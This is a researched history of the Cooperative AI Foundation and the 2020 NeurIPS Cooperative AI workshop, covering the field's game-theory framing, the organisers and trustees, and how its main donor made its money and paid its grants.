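# The Cooperative AI Foundation and the NeurIPS Cooperative AI Workshops of 2020 and 2021

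## What cooperative AI is, and who ran and paid for the 2020 workshop

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a British charity that supports research on cooperation between people and AI systems. Its founders were largely organisers of the first Cooperative AI workshop, a one-day research meeting held online in December 2020. Four of the workshop's nine organisers sat on the Foundation's first board of five. The Foundation's money came from outside the group of organisers. In 2021 it announced on its home page that the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss nonprofit, had committed $15 million. The Foundation then sponsored the second workshop, in December 2021.

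### Two cars at a junction

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help people, machines and institutions find and keep to arrangements that benefit them all. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest early account of the subject, and road traffic is one of its two main examples.

Suppose two self-driving cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. Each passenger wants to go first, but neither wants a crash. Their interests partly agree and partly conflict, which game theorists call mixed motives. The situation resembles the game of Chicken. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two drivers who both give way get 1 point each. If only one gives way, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If both press on in the hope of getting 1.5, both get 0.

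The paper names four capabilities that help in such cases. The first is understanding. A car that can tell what the other driver wants, and whether the other has seen it, can predict what will happen next. The second is communication, which lets one car signal that it will wait. But in Chicken each side also gains by announcing that it is coming through and pretending not to hear the reply, so talk alone may fail. The third is commitment. If one car can visibly bind itself to going, the other does best by waiting, because a payoff of 0.5 is better than 0. The fourth is institutions, meaning shared rules and the bodies behind them. For example, a rule that gives priority to the car on the right settles who goes first before the cars meet.

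Commitment matters even more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is no misunderstanding. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (1.5 against 1, or 0 against −0.5), so both defect and get 0. If one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if, and only if, the other does, the other player gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so cooperating becomes the better choice. Much of the paper is about how machines might make such promises believable, including through reputation systems, automated contracts and tamper-proof hardware.

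Traffic is a good first example, but the field mostly studies other problems. The paper's other example is pandemic preparedness, where governments would gain from sharing data and supplies but may break their agreements in a crisis. Students taking *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's later course, have to explain why the field might not focus on roads, which already attract a lot of research.

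Dafoe and colleagues also separate their subject from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine's goals match its owner's intentions. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between one person and one machine, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between parties who each have their own interests. Solving the first doesn't necessarily solve the second, because both cars at the junction could do what their passengers want and still collide.

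Skill at cooperating can also do harm. Firms whose pricing software learns to cooperate form a cartel, and a party that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" hypothesizes that large gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm if they spread widely. It argues that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, that equal gains in the power to coerce tend to cancel out (as when two chess players both train), and that in biology and history larger cooperative groups have tended to beat smaller predatory ones. The argument depends heavily on the skills spreading widely, because the gains in coercion no longer cancel out if a few parties acquire them well before everyone else. The paper leaves open when the harms would outweigh the benefits.

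### One effort, a paper and a meeting

The first draft of the paper dates from August 2019. On 4 June 2020, a statement of aims by some of the same authors began circulating among possible co-organisers of a workshop. The statement appeared on the workshop's website on 1 September, and the paper reproduces it as an appendix. The idea therefore seems to be older than the group that ran the workshop. The version of the paper in circulation is dated 15 December 2020, three days after the workshop, though it carries a note that its authors prepared it for the event.

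Four of the eight authors were also workshop organisers: Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. Seven of the eight worked at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. The eighth, Dafoe, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford. In its annual report for 2020, GovAI presented the workshop and the paper as part of the same effort and counted itself among the workshop's co-organisers. The authors also thank two other organisers, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, for their comments.

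The workshop took place at NeurIPS, a leading yearly conference on machine learning. Alongside the main programme, volunteer researchers propose and run many one-day meetings, each on a single theme. AIhub's *What's happening at NeurIPS this week* (2020) lists others on medical imaging, finance, economic policy and how babies learn. The format was also ordinary. Speakers recorded their talks in advance, took questions live and met paper authors in an online poster hall, much as NeurIPS (2020) describes for that year's workshop on meta-learning.

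A workshop can put a new field's name on the programme of a large conference and give scattered researchers a reason to write for one another. Presenting a paper there carries less weight than publishing it. The call for papers, EasyChair's *CoopAI2020* (2020), set a limit of eight pages and promised double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Accepted papers would count as "non-archival", so their authors could still publish the same work in a journal or at a conference. A workshop also lasts only a day and has no paid staff, so a field needs other support as well if it is to last.

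### The meeting of 12 December 2020

The official programme, NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020), names nine organisers. Seven of them had a part in the day.

| Organiser | Affiliation in December 2020 | Part in the programme | Author of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thore Graepel | DeepMind | Opening talk, with Dafoe | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | None | No |
| Vincent Conitzer | Duke University (probably) | None | No |
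| Allan Dafoe | University of Oxford | Opening talk, with Graepel | Yes |
| Gillian Hadfield | University of Toronto | Welcome and invited talk | No |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Closing remarks | No |
| Sarit Kraus | Bar-Ilan University | Invited talk | No |
| Kate Larson | DeepMind and University of Waterloo | Chair of the panel | Yes |
| Yoram Bachrach | DeepMind | Welcome and question session | Yes |

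The programme gives affiliations only for speakers, so those of Amodei and Conitzer must come from other sources. Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December, and staff had heard of it at a meeting earlier that month. The evidence for Conitzer is indirect. *Keynote Speakers*, a later list of speakers at another event, still places him at Duke. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2020) instead lists Amodei as head of Anthropic and Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon, posts they took up after the workshop, and omits Horvitz from the organisers.

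The workshop lasted just over seven and a half hours. Graepel and Dafoe opened it with a talk with the same title as the paper. Five invited talks followed, two of them by organisers. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin spoke about machines that must work as a team without coordinating beforehand. Hadfield, a legal scholar, spoke about the norms that cooperation depends on, and Kraus discussed collaboration between people and software agents. William Isaac of DeepMind asked whether cooperation could make AI fairer. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, divided the field's problems into playing a game well and designing a better one. Dafoe and colleagues credit him with the conjecture that designing a better game is the harder and more important problem.

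Larson then chaired a panel with Natasha Jaques of Google, Jeffrey Rosenschein of the Hebrew University and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Rosenschein and Wooldridge had both spent long careers studying systems of many interacting agents.

The organisers accepted 26 papers. Four received best-paper awards and a short talk each:

- *Too many cooks*, by Rose Wang and colleagues, on agents that use Bayesian inference to coordinate shared work
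- *Learning Social Learning*, by Kamal Ndousse and colleagues
- *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues
- *Watch-And-Help*, by Xavier Puig and colleagues, a test of how well a machine can perceive what a person is doing and lend a hand

The other 22 papers ranged from bidding in bridge and the board game Diplomacy to voting in the Israeli parliament, and one, by Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer, dealt with people who delegate their decisions to software. Judging by their subjects, at least three of the four winners concern helpers and teammates who want the same thing. Mixed motives, which the paper urges researchers to study, are more common among the other papers than among the winners.

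All eight of the paper's authors were among the workshop's 49 reviewers, as were six of its nine organisers. Such overlap is common at small workshops, but it means that the 26 accepted papers are weak evidence of interest from people with no previous tie to the project.

### Who paid

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists DeepMind, the Knowledge 4 All Foundation and the Partnership on AI as sponsors of the 2020 workshop. Knowledge 4 All is a British nonprofit that grew out of a European network of machine-learning researchers and had long supported NeurIPS workshops. The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. The amounts they gave are not public, but the only stated use of the money was to help participants from underrepresented groups with registration fees, which suggests the sums were modest. DeepMind also contributed a large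 share of the working time, since it employed three of the organisers and all but one of the paper's authors.

CERR is not on the list of sponsors or among the backers GovAI thanked for their support in 2020, who were Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council. This suggests that CERR, the Foundation's funder, did not pay for the workshop that came before it. But the Foundation has revised its page about the workshop since 2020, and a list of sponsors would not show whether anyone at CERR was already talking to the organisers.

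### Older roots

In their paper, Dafoe and colleagues credit decades of earlier work, so it is hard to argue that the workshop seeded the field in any strong sense. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers simulated groups of agents with tools from game theory and evolutionary programming. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton published their study of the evolution of cooperation in 1981, and Axelrod's 1984 book analyzed tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. During the 1990s, the emphasis moved from simulating such systems to building them for auctions, negotiation and resource sharing.

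The clearest forerunner was Sarit Kraus, one of the organisers. In 1997 she argued that researchers should study mixed motives as well as teams with a single goal, and should draw on several disciplines. She sorted the problems by how far the agents' interests agree, how many agents there are and of what kind, how many resources communication takes, and whether the agents can build institutions. Dafoe and colleagues say these dimensions also appear in their own paper.

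Researchers also had places to meet. ALA (2020), a workshop on learning agents attached to the main conference on multi-agent systems, had met online that spring, with invited speakers and live questions. Other groups were writing their own agendas. The paper mentions a November 2020 statement on AI and cooperation from the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body. That statement dealt mostly with people working alongside machines. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is a separate programme that draws on international relations and game theory as well as machine learning.

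The organisers added a name, an agenda and a regular place for the subject at a machine-learning conference. Dafoe and colleagues argue that other labels, such as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory", do not make clear what the research is for. They describe the field as a bet that people in separate areas would have useful conversations if they shared a goal and a vocabulary, and compare it to the bet behind organising a workshop.

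The agenda rested partly on a count of citations. Using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", the authors sorted papers about several agents by whether the agents' interests agreed, conflicted or did some of both. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), around 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict. The figure was 2 per cent for economics and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. The authors acknowledge that keywords are a crude way to sort papers. But if the pattern is right, the neglect of cooperation lay within machine learning, and specialists in multi-agent systems had much less to correct. The workshop then looks more like an attempt to bring an existing subject into machine learning, a larger and richer field, than the start of a new one.

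In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Cooperative AI*, an employee of the Foundation still called cooperative AI an "emerging field" and complained of how little there was for beginners to read. The 2020 workshop's web address, which the paper gives at the end of its summary for readers who want to follow the conversation, now belongs to the Foundation.

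## How the workshop's organisers came to run the Foundation

The workshop's web address was the field's name followed by ".com". In September 2020 EasyChair directed authors there for the call for papers, and NeurIPS linked to it from the workshop's listing. The next year the same site had a page about the Cooperative AI Foundation, describing it as a "forthcoming" charity with a "prospective" board of trustees. The workshop also had a Google site, which gained a page about the Foundation too. That page describes the charity as "new" and omits the word "prospective", so the text is probably a little later.

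Whoever maintained the workshop's website probably handed it over deliberately, seeing the Foundation as the workshop's successor. The names on the announcement and on the board are better evidence of the connection between the two.

### The commentary in *Nature*

The Foundation dates its public announcement to 4 May 2021, when *Nature* published a four-page commentary titled "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel wrote it, and all six had helped organise the workshop five months earlier. The other three organisers, Amodei, Conitzer and Kraus, were not co-authors.

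The Cheriton School of Computer Science, Larson's department at the University of Waterloo, summarised the argument in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021). AI assistants and recommendation systems deal with billions of people every day but understand little about them. These systems will also increasingly deal with one another, on roads, in financial markets and in security, where failures to cooperate could do serious harm. Larson and her colleagues therefore wanted more research on cooperative games, social norms, and tools and infrastructure that help people cooperate. They also wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists.

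A would-be funder needs to know whether cooperative intelligence is, as claimed, unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If it would emerge anyway as systems improved, a charity devoted to it would add little. The Cooperative AI Foundation later made this question one of its three tests for choosing research. Alongside importance and tractability, it considers "neglectedness", meaning whether someone would probably do the work without its support. The citation count in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" is weak evidence for the claim, because the claim is a forecast and the count covers only past work.

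Three of the six authors (Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz) were also prospective trustees of the Foundation, which would fund the research they were publicly arguing for. This overlap is normal when researchers set up a funding body, but the commentary can't serve as an outside opinion on whether the field needed such a body.

### From web page to registered charity

The Foundation became a legal entity on 30 June 2021, eight weeks after the announcement. It was first called "Cooperative AI Foundation Ltd" and dropped the "Ltd" on 8 July, according to Companies House's *Filing history for Cooperative AI Foundation*, part of the official register of British companies. It is a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that many British charities use. Its trustees are also its directors under company law.

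For the next seventeen months the Foundation was a company but not a registered charity. It was already active in the year to June 2022, when it had two employees on average, ran events and made grants. According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document Cooperative AI Foundation*, the company amended its articles by special resolution on 17 November 2022. Companies House registered the new version on 7 December, and the Charity Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation* lists 12 December as the date the charity was registered. This order suggests that the company changed its articles to qualify for registration.

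The charity's two legal purposes are to advance education and research on AI, with a focus on cooperative intelligence, and to protect the public by promoting the safe use, development and regulation of AI. The second purpose doesn't mention cooperation, so the trustees can pursue a wider range of work than the workshop's call for papers suggests. In 2024, for example, the Foundation helped draft the European Union's code of practice for AI, where it argued for attention to the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

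All five people on the prospective list must have been directors from the day the company was incorporated. The company filed no appointment or resignation of a director between then and November 2023, and its first accounts as a charity list the same five (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2022).

### Where the nine organisers went

Seven of the nine organisers have held a role at the Foundation, and five have sat on its board.

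| Organiser of the 2020 workshop | Author of the *Nature* commentary | Role at the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Yes | Founding trustee; chair until 14 May 2025; still a trustee |
| Gillian Hadfield | Yes | Founding trustee; chair since 15 May 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz | Yes | Founding trustee; left in late 2025 or in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | No | Founding trustee; resigned on 1 March 2025 |
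| Thore Graepel | Yes | Trustee since 2 October 2025 |
| Kate Larson | Yes | Adviser |
| Vincent Conitzer | No | Adviser |
| Yoram Bachrach | Yes | None listed |
| Sarit Kraus | No | None listed |

Amodei was one of four workshop organisers who became founding trustees. His role as an organiser was the only tie to the project that he shared with the other three before they joined the board. He did not write the commentary or "Open Problems", and he had no part in the workshop's programme.

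Of the people who wrote the commentary, only Graepel, Bachrach and Larson had no seat in 2021. All three worked at DeepMind at the time of the workshop. DeepMind may have limited outside posts, or the founders may have wanted some distance from the company that employed seven of the eight people who wrote "Open Problems". Both explanations are guesses. Dafoe has since joined DeepMind and kept his seat, so if DeepMind did have such a limit, it did not last.

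Larson and Conitzer probably became advisers in 2024 or later, because in its accounts for 2023 the Foundation still described its advisers as an informal circle and expected some to take official roles the following year. Conitzer had already spoken in the Foundation's online seminar series in January 2022, and Hadfield spoke in it that May. Other advisers with ties to the 2020 project include Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who co-wrote "Open Problems", and Natasha Jaques, who sat on the workshop's panel.

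The Foundation does not list Bachrach or Kraus among its trustees, advisers, affiliates or staff. Kraus's absence is notable because her work in the 1990s anticipated much of the field's agenda.

### The funder's seat

The fifth founding trustee, Ruairi Donnelly, came from the funder, CERR, which took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later became Macroscopic Ventures. The workshop's organisers held the other four seats on the board.

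Donnelly also connected the Foundation to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that tries to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. Most of CLR's research concerns how to keep AI systems out of catastrophic conflicts. Donnelly chaired its board from July 2021 to July 2023. CLR's trustees wrote in its *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) that CLR's staff had advised on the Foundation's creation and had given it advice and administrative help as it began operations. They also wrote that Polaris funded CLR and that CLR had advised Polaris on its grants.

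This complicates a simpler account from GovAI, the institute that Dafoe directed. In a summary of "Open Problems", which Dafoe wrote with colleagues, GovAI said that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". The paper may well have persuaded the funder. But GovAI had reason to think highly of its director's work, and CERR mentioned neither the paper nor the workshop in its statement about the commitment. CERR described its interest as research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations". People close to the funder were already working on conflict between AI systems, so the paper may have given them a good way to fund work on a problem they already cared about. CLR's word "advised" suggests that somebody else took the lead, but neither account identifies who first approached whom.

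CLR seems to have influenced the Foundation's ideas as well as its paperwork. In March 2022 Jesse Clifton, who led CLR's largest research programme, gave a Foundation seminar with Sammy Martin, also of CLR, on "differential progress", which the Foundation has adopted as a principle for funding. It means favouring skills that raise welfare in many settings over skills that are equally useful for deception, manipulation or threats. The seminar list gives the Foundation as one of Clifton's affiliations, three years before he became a trustee.

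The principle of differential progress is more cautious than the hypothesis in "Open Problems" that widespread gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. A funder that follows the principle does not have to rely on that hypothesis, because it tries to choose the safer skills. But safer skills are hard to tell apart from riskier ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that understanding another agent helps with deceiving it as well as with cooperating.

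### What the trustees decide

The trustees set the charity's overall strategy, appoint its executives and fix their salaries, approve its main policies, and decide on any spending above £200,000. The staff handle everything else. A committee that includes outside advisers makes recommendations on grants, and the trustees or the executives make the final decision, depending on the size of the grant.

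Executives could approve grants of up to £200,000 on their own, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*. The limit is £50,000 in the Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. The Foundation's 2024 grants included £276,001 to the University of Michigan and £233,416 to the University of Washington, which would need the trustees' approval under either limit. Grants of £169,401 to Harvard University and £54,544 to MATS Research, which supports early-career researchers, would need it only under the newer limit.

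The trustees' control over individual grants has grown as the charity has taken on more staff. The trustees are volunteers and received no pay in 2023 or 2024. The Foundation reported no transactions with related parties in 2024.

### The board since 2025

The founding board stayed intact for more than three and a half years. The Foundation had planned to recruit new trustees in 2024, but the first change came on 1 March 2025, when Amodei resigned. By then he had led Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, for several years. The charity did not explain his resignation in its accounts.

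On 15 May 2025 Hadfield succeeded Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang joined the board. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador. In *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*, Norman and Hammond (2025) stressed Tang's part in building a Taiwanese platform for public participation that led to changes in tax software and cancer treatment rules. Tang was the first trustee from neither the workshop nor the funder.

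Donnelly left the board on 6 June 2025, and Clifton joined it the same day. Clifton is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, so the funder still has a seat. The timing suggests that the board regards the seat as the funder's, whether or not a rule reserves it.

Graepel followed on 2 October. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, introduced him as an author of two papers "that launched cooperative AI as a field", presumably "Open Problems" and the *Nature* commentary. That description is generous, since work on the subject goes back decades. They mentioned that he had been a director of the Partnership on AI, one of the workshop's sponsors, but not that he had organised the workshop.

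Horvitz's departure is harder to date. Company data from about November 2025 still list him as a director of the Foundation, but a 2026 copy of its charity register entry and its current list of trustees do not include him, so he must have left in between.

The board is therefore back to five: Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Clifton and Tang. Organisers of the 2020 workshop hold three of the seats, down from four but still a majority. Dafoe and Graepel both work at Google DeepMind, which had no employee on the board that the Foundation announced in 2021. In 2026 the Foundation opened a $10 million fund to applicants for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, and DeepMind is a partner in that fund.

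None of the people who have managed the charity from day to day organised the workshop. Lewis Hammond was acting executive director in 2022. In 2023 he became research director and began sharing the leadership with a managing director, David Norman. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would become the Foundation's first chief executive in October 2026. She came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, where she had worked on strategy for two years.

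## The $15 million commitment: its source and how it was paid

Nearly all the money behind the Foundation's staff and grants has come from one donor, the Swiss nonprofit CERR.

### The funder and its promise

CERR makes investments as well as grants. It dates from 2019, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Polaris Ventures*, so it was about two years old when it made its promise to the Foundation. It has changed its name twice. The second change, from Polaris Ventures to Macroscopic Ventures, probably came between mid-2024 and mid-2025, because the Foundation's trustees used the older name in accounts they approved in June 2024 and the newer one in accounts they approved in July 2025.

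Under its first two names, the charity made grants in artificial intelligence, decision theory, game theory, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies, so it had an obvious reason to like research that applies game theory to AI. The clearest statement of that reason is in EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a wiki entry last edited in April 2026, which lists three aims. The first is to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) from conflict, with cooperative AI as the example of how to do it. The other two are to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people and to improve the welfare of AI systems. CERR may well have reasoned the same way in 2021, but it did not say so explicitly when it announced the money.

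The Cooperative AI Foundation posted CERR's three-sentence announcement on the workshop's Google site in May 2021. In it, CERR stated the amount, described itself and endorsed the Foundation's mission, but mentioned no payment dates, instalments or conditions. The Foundation called the commitment "initial", which left room for further funding.

CERR did not explain how it came to know the workshop's organisers, and neither did the Foundation, on the same page or in its later accounts. CLR, which advised on the Foundation's creation, is the most likely go-between. It was certainly familiar with CERR's finances by the time of the workshop. An earlier version of the EA Forum entry took its figure for CERR's wealth from CLR's review of 2020, which was published on 8 December, four days before the workshop. This makes an introduction through CLR plausible, but it is not evidence that one took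 place.

### From salary to tokens

In February 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported where most of CERR's wealth had come from. Ruairi Donnelly, the founding trustee from CERR, was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and became chief of staff of FTX, a closely related exchange, when it launched in 2019. He and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, shared an interest in AI and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

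FTX issued its own digital token, FTT, for use on the exchange. A few weeks before public trading began, it let early employees buy FTT for 5 cents each. According to *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the *Journal*'s story, Donnelly asked FTX to convert $562,000 of his salary into FTT. At that price, this would buy 11.24 million tokens. FTX sent the tokens, at his request, to the Swiss charity he had co-founded.

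When public trading opened at $1, the tokens were worth $11.24 million, twenty times the salary Donnelly had given up for them. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while he still worked at FTX. The cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato added in its summary of the story that he left FTX and Alameda later in 2020 to concentrate on the charity, which then began investing in AI companies.

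Donnelly's lawyer gave the size of the donation, and the charity's financial statements confirm that FTX sent the tokens as a grant. The claim that most of the charity's wealth came from that donation has weaker support, since the *Journal* attributed it to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The sums are at least compatible with it. CERR had about $45 million in late 2020, four times what the tokens were worth at $1. For most of that to have come from the donation, the charity must have sold some tokens at much higher prices, kept some as the price rose, or invested the proceeds very well. Earlier versions of the EA Forum entry put its wealth at about $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets that were hard to sell. By July 2022 it had fallen to around $200 million.

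These swings make it hard to judge how generous the commitment was. The $15 million was a third of what CERR had in late 2020 but only about 4 per cent of what it had in late May 2021, a few weeks after the announcement. The date when CERR settled on the figure is unknown.

Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, disputed any suggestion that the charity had depended on FTX's money. He told the *Journal* that the tokens stood in for unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds", and that nobody had accused his client of misconduct. His firm, Mintz, repeated this in *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*. (The institute's version of the headline has "Insider" instead of "Employee", and the *Journal* may have changed it.) Halperin also said that Donnelly had meant to give part of his income to charity since joining Alameda in 2017.

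The reply answers the question of who owned the tokens, but the gift's high value still came from FTX selling FTT to its staff at a twentieth of the opening price and the public then paying far more.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with some of the charity's money still on the exchange. CryptoPotato reported that about $30 million of the charity's $150 million was stuck there in February 2023, and that Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for a fraction of their face value. It is unclear whether he found a buyer or how much the charity recovered.

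The reporting shows at most that a fortune made largely from FTT backed the commitment. It does not show which dollars reached the Foundation. By 2021 CERR had sold tokens, invested in companies and received at least one other gift, FTT worth $30,000 from a colleague of Donnelly's. A charity that pays its grants from a common pool cannot match a particular grant to a particular gift.

### What reached the Foundation

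The Foundation's accounts as a charity begin on 1 July 2022, when it had reserves of £126,704. The figures for "2022" therefore cover only six months. The Foundation had already spent a year running events and making grants, but these accounts do not include the income that paid for them. The totals below match those in the *Financial history* part of the Charity Commission's register.

| Period | Donations | Other income | Spending | Reserves at the end |
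|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,939 | £4 | £91,509 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,948,409 | £22,317 | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,360,012 | £8,165 | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 |

The first row is misleading about how much money the Foundation had. Under accounting rules, a charity counts a donation as income once it is entitled to the money, even if the money arrives later. At the end of 2022 the Cooperative AI Foundation recorded £2,263,433 of "prepayments and accrued income", which combines bills paid in advance with income still owed. The Foundation had spent only £91,509 in six months, so it cannot have paid many bills in advance, and almost all of this must have been income owed to it. Only about £160,000 of the period's donations had arrived as cash.

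The Foundation did not name the debtor, but it was almost certainly Polaris, as CERR was called by then, because no other large donor appears in the accounts. There is no direct evidence that the collapse of FTX, the month before the year ended, delayed the payment. The large sum may have been outstanding at the end of the year only because of when a tranche fell due.

In 2023, the year after the bankruptcy, the funder apparently paid both the outstanding sum and the 2023 tranche, while it had $30 million frozen on FTX. The amount owed to the Foundation fell to £15,429 during the year, and the Foundation's cash rose from £201,436 to £3,605,905.

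Much of the cash was already committed. The Foundation counts a grant as spent when it makes the offer, unless the offer is conditional, and at the end of 2023 it had £1.54 million in liabilities. Most of that was probably grants it had offered but not yet paid. Exchange rates also affected its budget, since CERR had promised dollars and the Foundation keeps its accounts in pounds. It lost £75,637 on foreign transactions in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024.

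The notes on related parties are meant to disclose a charity's dealings with people or bodies close to its trustees. The Foundation reported no such dealings for 2023 or 2024, although Donnelly sat on its board throughout and Polaris was its main donor. This need not be an error. Under British accounting standards, sharing a director does not by itself make two organisations related, and the main test is whether one person controls or strongly influences both. A reader who relied on the notes alone would therefore miss the connection between the board and the donor.

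### $15 million and $11.4 million

In its 2023 accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation described that year's £1,948,409 as one tranche of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris. For 2024 it reported in dollars, giving a tranche of $3.0 million out of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. The two totals agree at a rate of about $1.27 to the pound, so they evidently refer to the same commitment.

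That promise is $3.6 million smaller than the one CERR announced in 2021. The Foundation does not explain the difference in either set of accounts.

It also does not state which four years it means. If they ran from 2022 to 2025, the donations in the table count towards the total and leave about £2.2 million for the last year. If they ran from 2023 to 2026, the 2022 donations were separate, and about £4.6 million remained for the last two years. Either remainder is a little over £2 million a year, close to what the Foundation had been receiving, so the amounts are consistent with both periods.

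Donations from July 2022 to December 2024 totalled £6,732,360, or about $8.6 million at the same exchange rate. That is 57 per cent of the announced $15 million, and it excludes anything CERR paid in the Foundation's first year.

The Foundation still gives the larger figure in public. On its website in 2026, it described itself as "a new charitable entity" with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic. The charity was five years old by then, so someone had evidently updated the funder's name in an old sentence and left the rest alone. The Foundation's spring 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, includes the same sum. Neither source is good evidence that the full amount has been paid or is still due.

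The website also calls the money a "philanthropic endowment". An endowment is normally a lump sum that a charity invests so it can live off the returns, but the Foundation has received yearly tranches and keeps its reserves in cash. It therefore relies on its donor to keep paying, which makes it less independent than a charity with an endowment, which can keep operating if its donor loses interest.

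### The funder and Anthropic

Besides funding the charity on whose board Amodei sat, CERR invested in his company, Anthropic.

On 28 May 2021, twenty-four days after the Foundation's launch, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and CERR was one of the four other investors the company named. The following year Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round and again named CERR as an investor. Bankman-Fried led that round, and two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part.

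The company did not disclose how much CERR put in either time. According to CryptoPotato, the charity drew on money it had made from FTT, which would connect the tokens more directly to Anthropic than to the Foundation.

CERR therefore publicly backed two new organisations in the same month, as a donor to one and a shareholder in the other, and Amodei held a senior position in both. He might have introduced CERR to his fellow organisers, or he might have come to know CERR through the plans for the Foundation. The two deals might also have been independent, since CERR was looking for AI projects to support and few people were starting them. The announcements give only the dates on which the deals became public, so they don't establish which talks began first.

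The arrangement created overlapping interests. For almost four years, Amodei helped oversee a charity that depended on money from one of his company's investors. A trustee in that position might find it awkward to oppose the donor, and a donor with shares in Anthropic has a financial stake in how AI companies fare. This is different from a trustee steering the charity's money to himself, and Anthropic is not among the grant recipients the Foundation listed for 2023 and 2024.

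### How far the Foundation still depends on one donor

The 2023 tranche equalled the Foundation's donations for that year to the pound and made up 99 per cent of its income. In 2024 the $3.0 million tranche accounted for nearly all the donations, which made up 99.7 per cent of income. Most of the remaining income was money towards event costs, £21,393 in 2023 and £7,038 in 2024. The Foundation did not use interest-bearing accounts. At 4 per cent interest, the £3.6 million it held at the end of 2023 would have earned about £144,000 in a year, many times what it raised from everyone except its main donor.

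The foundation's reserves of £2.72 million at the end of 2024 would have covered about nineteen months of spending at that year's rate. If it had made no new grants, they would have lasted almost four years, since staff, events and other running costs came to about £700,000. The trustees' target for reserves is much lower, at three months of general operating costs, or roughly £150,000.

These figures may be out of date. A May 2026 register summary for the Cooperative AI Foundation has no accounts after 2024, so it does not show whether the charity found other donors in 2025 or whether Macroscopic made a new commitment.

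The tranches matter much more to the Foundation than to Macroscopic. Macroscopic gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum entry, so a tranche the size of the 2024 one would be about a tenth of its yearly giving. It also expects to grow. In *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, the charity describes a team of 14 that deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. Macroscopic still has an employee on the Foundation's board and could easily afford to replace the tranches when they end, but it could just as easily decide that other projects deserve the money more.

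The Foundation's plans for 2024 included persuading other funders that cooperative AI was worth supporting. The largest result so far is a joint call for research on interacting AI agents, which the Foundation announced on 11 June 2026 in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government research funder. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports the call. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind explained its interest by arguing that most safety tests examine one model at a time and could miss behaviour that appears only in groups.

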